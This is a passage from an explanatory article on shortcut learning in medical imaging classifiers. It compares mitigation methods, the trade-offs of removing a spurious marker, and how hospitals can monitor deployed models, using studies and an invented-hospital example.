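| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
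| Mutual information penalty | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Rebalancing alone achieves most of the improvement, and no other method clearly beats it on the X-rays. The mutual information penalty does as well as the best combination but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 for the combination. When Müller and Berens varied how often the shortcut matched the label, the methods made little difference on the digits until it matched in more than 85% of cases, while several already helped on the X-rays at between 70% and 85%. All these experiments dealt with a single known shortcut, and Müller and Berens warn that a network may start using another when it can no longer use the first.

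Methods based on invariance across sites can work without anyone naming the shortcut. They need training data from several hospitals, and they favour features whose relation to the disease is the same in all of them. With data from the example hospital and from one where the token is on a random half of images, such a method should drop the token, because its likelihood ratio is 9 in the first hospital and 1 in the second. It should keep the patch, whose ratio is 3.5 in both. If all the hospitals used the token in the same way, the data would provide no basis for dropping it.

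Kina and Petersen correct the network's outputs without changing the network. They argue that ordinary training in effect gives patients with and without a drain different starting probabilities of disease, so they recalibrate each group as if the disease were equally common in both. For the mixed model, they would divide the odds by 9 when the marker is present and multiply them by 9 when it is absent. An image with both marker and patch then drops from 89% to 47%, and one with only the patch rises from 9% to 47%, so the output depends only on the lungs.

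In their drain experiment, this correction brought the AUC to 0.73 both for patients who fitted the pattern and for those who didn't. The network must therefore have learned real signs of a collapsed lung, which the drain had been masking. Applying the correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. It can also overcorrect, as it did with the two foundation models, where the corrected AUCs were higher for the patients who broke the pattern (0.87 and 0.89) than for those who fitted it (0.76 and 0.73).

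### What removal costs where the correlation holds

The same correction lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.73 for patients who fitted the pattern. Some loss is to be expected, because a shortcut is real evidence where its correlation holds. Grunenwald and colleagues' penalised text classifiers also did worse on data with the same correlation as the training data, and better on data where it was reversed. The benchmark by Müller and Berens can't measure this loss, since none of its test sets keeps the correlation from the training data.

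Fay and colleagues did include such a test, and the results differed between experiments. In the first, networks estimated from brain scans whether a person was young or old, with sex and the source of the scan as shortcuts. The penalty lowered accuracy from 96% to 84% where the correlations held and raised it from 27% to 83% where they were reversed. Rebalancing was nearly as accurate on the reversed data (82%) and more accurate where the correlations held (92%), but it more than tripled the size of the training set. In a second experiment, on effusion in chest X-rays, the penalty raised accuracy in both settings, from 83% to 86% where the correlations held and from 43% to 70% where they were reversed. Perhaps the shortcuts had kept the ordinary network from learning signs of effusion that would have helped it in both.

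For the invented hospitals, the cost is easy to count. The table gives errors per 1,000 patients, with the same prevalence everywhere.

| | Sick patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Marker-only model, example hospital | 20 | 80 |
| Marker-only model, token on a random half of images | 100 | 400 |
| Lung model, either hospital | 60 | 160 |

Replacing the marker-only model with the lung model would add 120 errors at the example hospital and prevent 280 at the other. A hospital that doesn't know which kind it is should expect fewer errors from the marker-only model as long as the chance of a broken correlation is below 30%. If it counts only missed patients, the threshold is 50%. Both thresholds rest on the assumption that 500 errors at once are no worse than 500 spread over many hospitals, which a cautious hospital might well reject.

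How much information is lost when the model stops using the marker also depends on who reads the output. The radiologist in the other building never sees the marker, so the model's output was their only source of that information. The ward doctor already knows which ward the patient is in, so they lose nothing and are no longer tempted to count the ward twice.

### Keeping a shortcut under watch

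Some correlations are worth keeping. Jabbour and colleagues point out that older people are at greater risk of pneumonia nearly everywhere, so taking age into account may improve a model. The token is a harder case because a few technicians could change its meaning in a morning. Keeping it is defensible if the model is used only at the example hospital, by people who don't already know the ward, and the technicians have agreed to warn these users before changing anything. The hospital should also arrange another check for patients without the token, because the model misses every sick patient among them, and these may be the patients nobody suspects of having the disease.

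Monitoring alone could be too slow. Suppose the hospital sees 250 patients a week and has a radiologist check 10 of the "healthy" outputs each week. Over four weeks, the radiologist should find about 1 sick patient among the 40 checked if the correlation holds, and about 8 if the token has become random. That difference is clear, but if the token has become random, the model has already made about 500 errors instead of 100. A call from the technicians would have alerted the hospital sooner. A hospital that uses the mixed model could also keep a version of the output without the marker's contribution, and switch to it as soon as there is any doubt.

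Professional bodies now recommend such local checks. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* advises hospitals to test a model on representative local data before using it, adjust its threshold if necessary, and keep monitoring it afterwards. It cites three American College of Radiology programmes: AI-LAB, for evaluating models on a hospital's own data, Assess-AI, for monitoring their performance in use, and ARCH-AI, a quality assurance scheme. It also notes similar proposals from other bodies, including the World Health Organization and Britain's NICE. Adjusting the threshold can help after a prevalence shift, but no threshold can make the marker-only model informative once its likelihood ratio is 1.

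*TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends monitoring the distribution of predicted risks while diagnoses are unavailable, and periodically retesting the model on newly collected patients. Monitoring predicted risks would not reveal a token placed on a random 26% of images, but retesting would. The review also advises hospitals to monitor subgroups separately, because stable average performance can hide a decline among some patients.

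Hospitals seem slow to follow this advice. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, they frequently rely on informal complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm, which may not reveal a problem promptly. The Mayo Clinic has introduced 17 of its own algorithms in radiology since 2019 and has recently increased its monitoring of them. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe that work in *State of the AI* and note that few other hospitals have published their experience, so there is little evidence yet of how quickly routine monitoring would detect a broken correlation.
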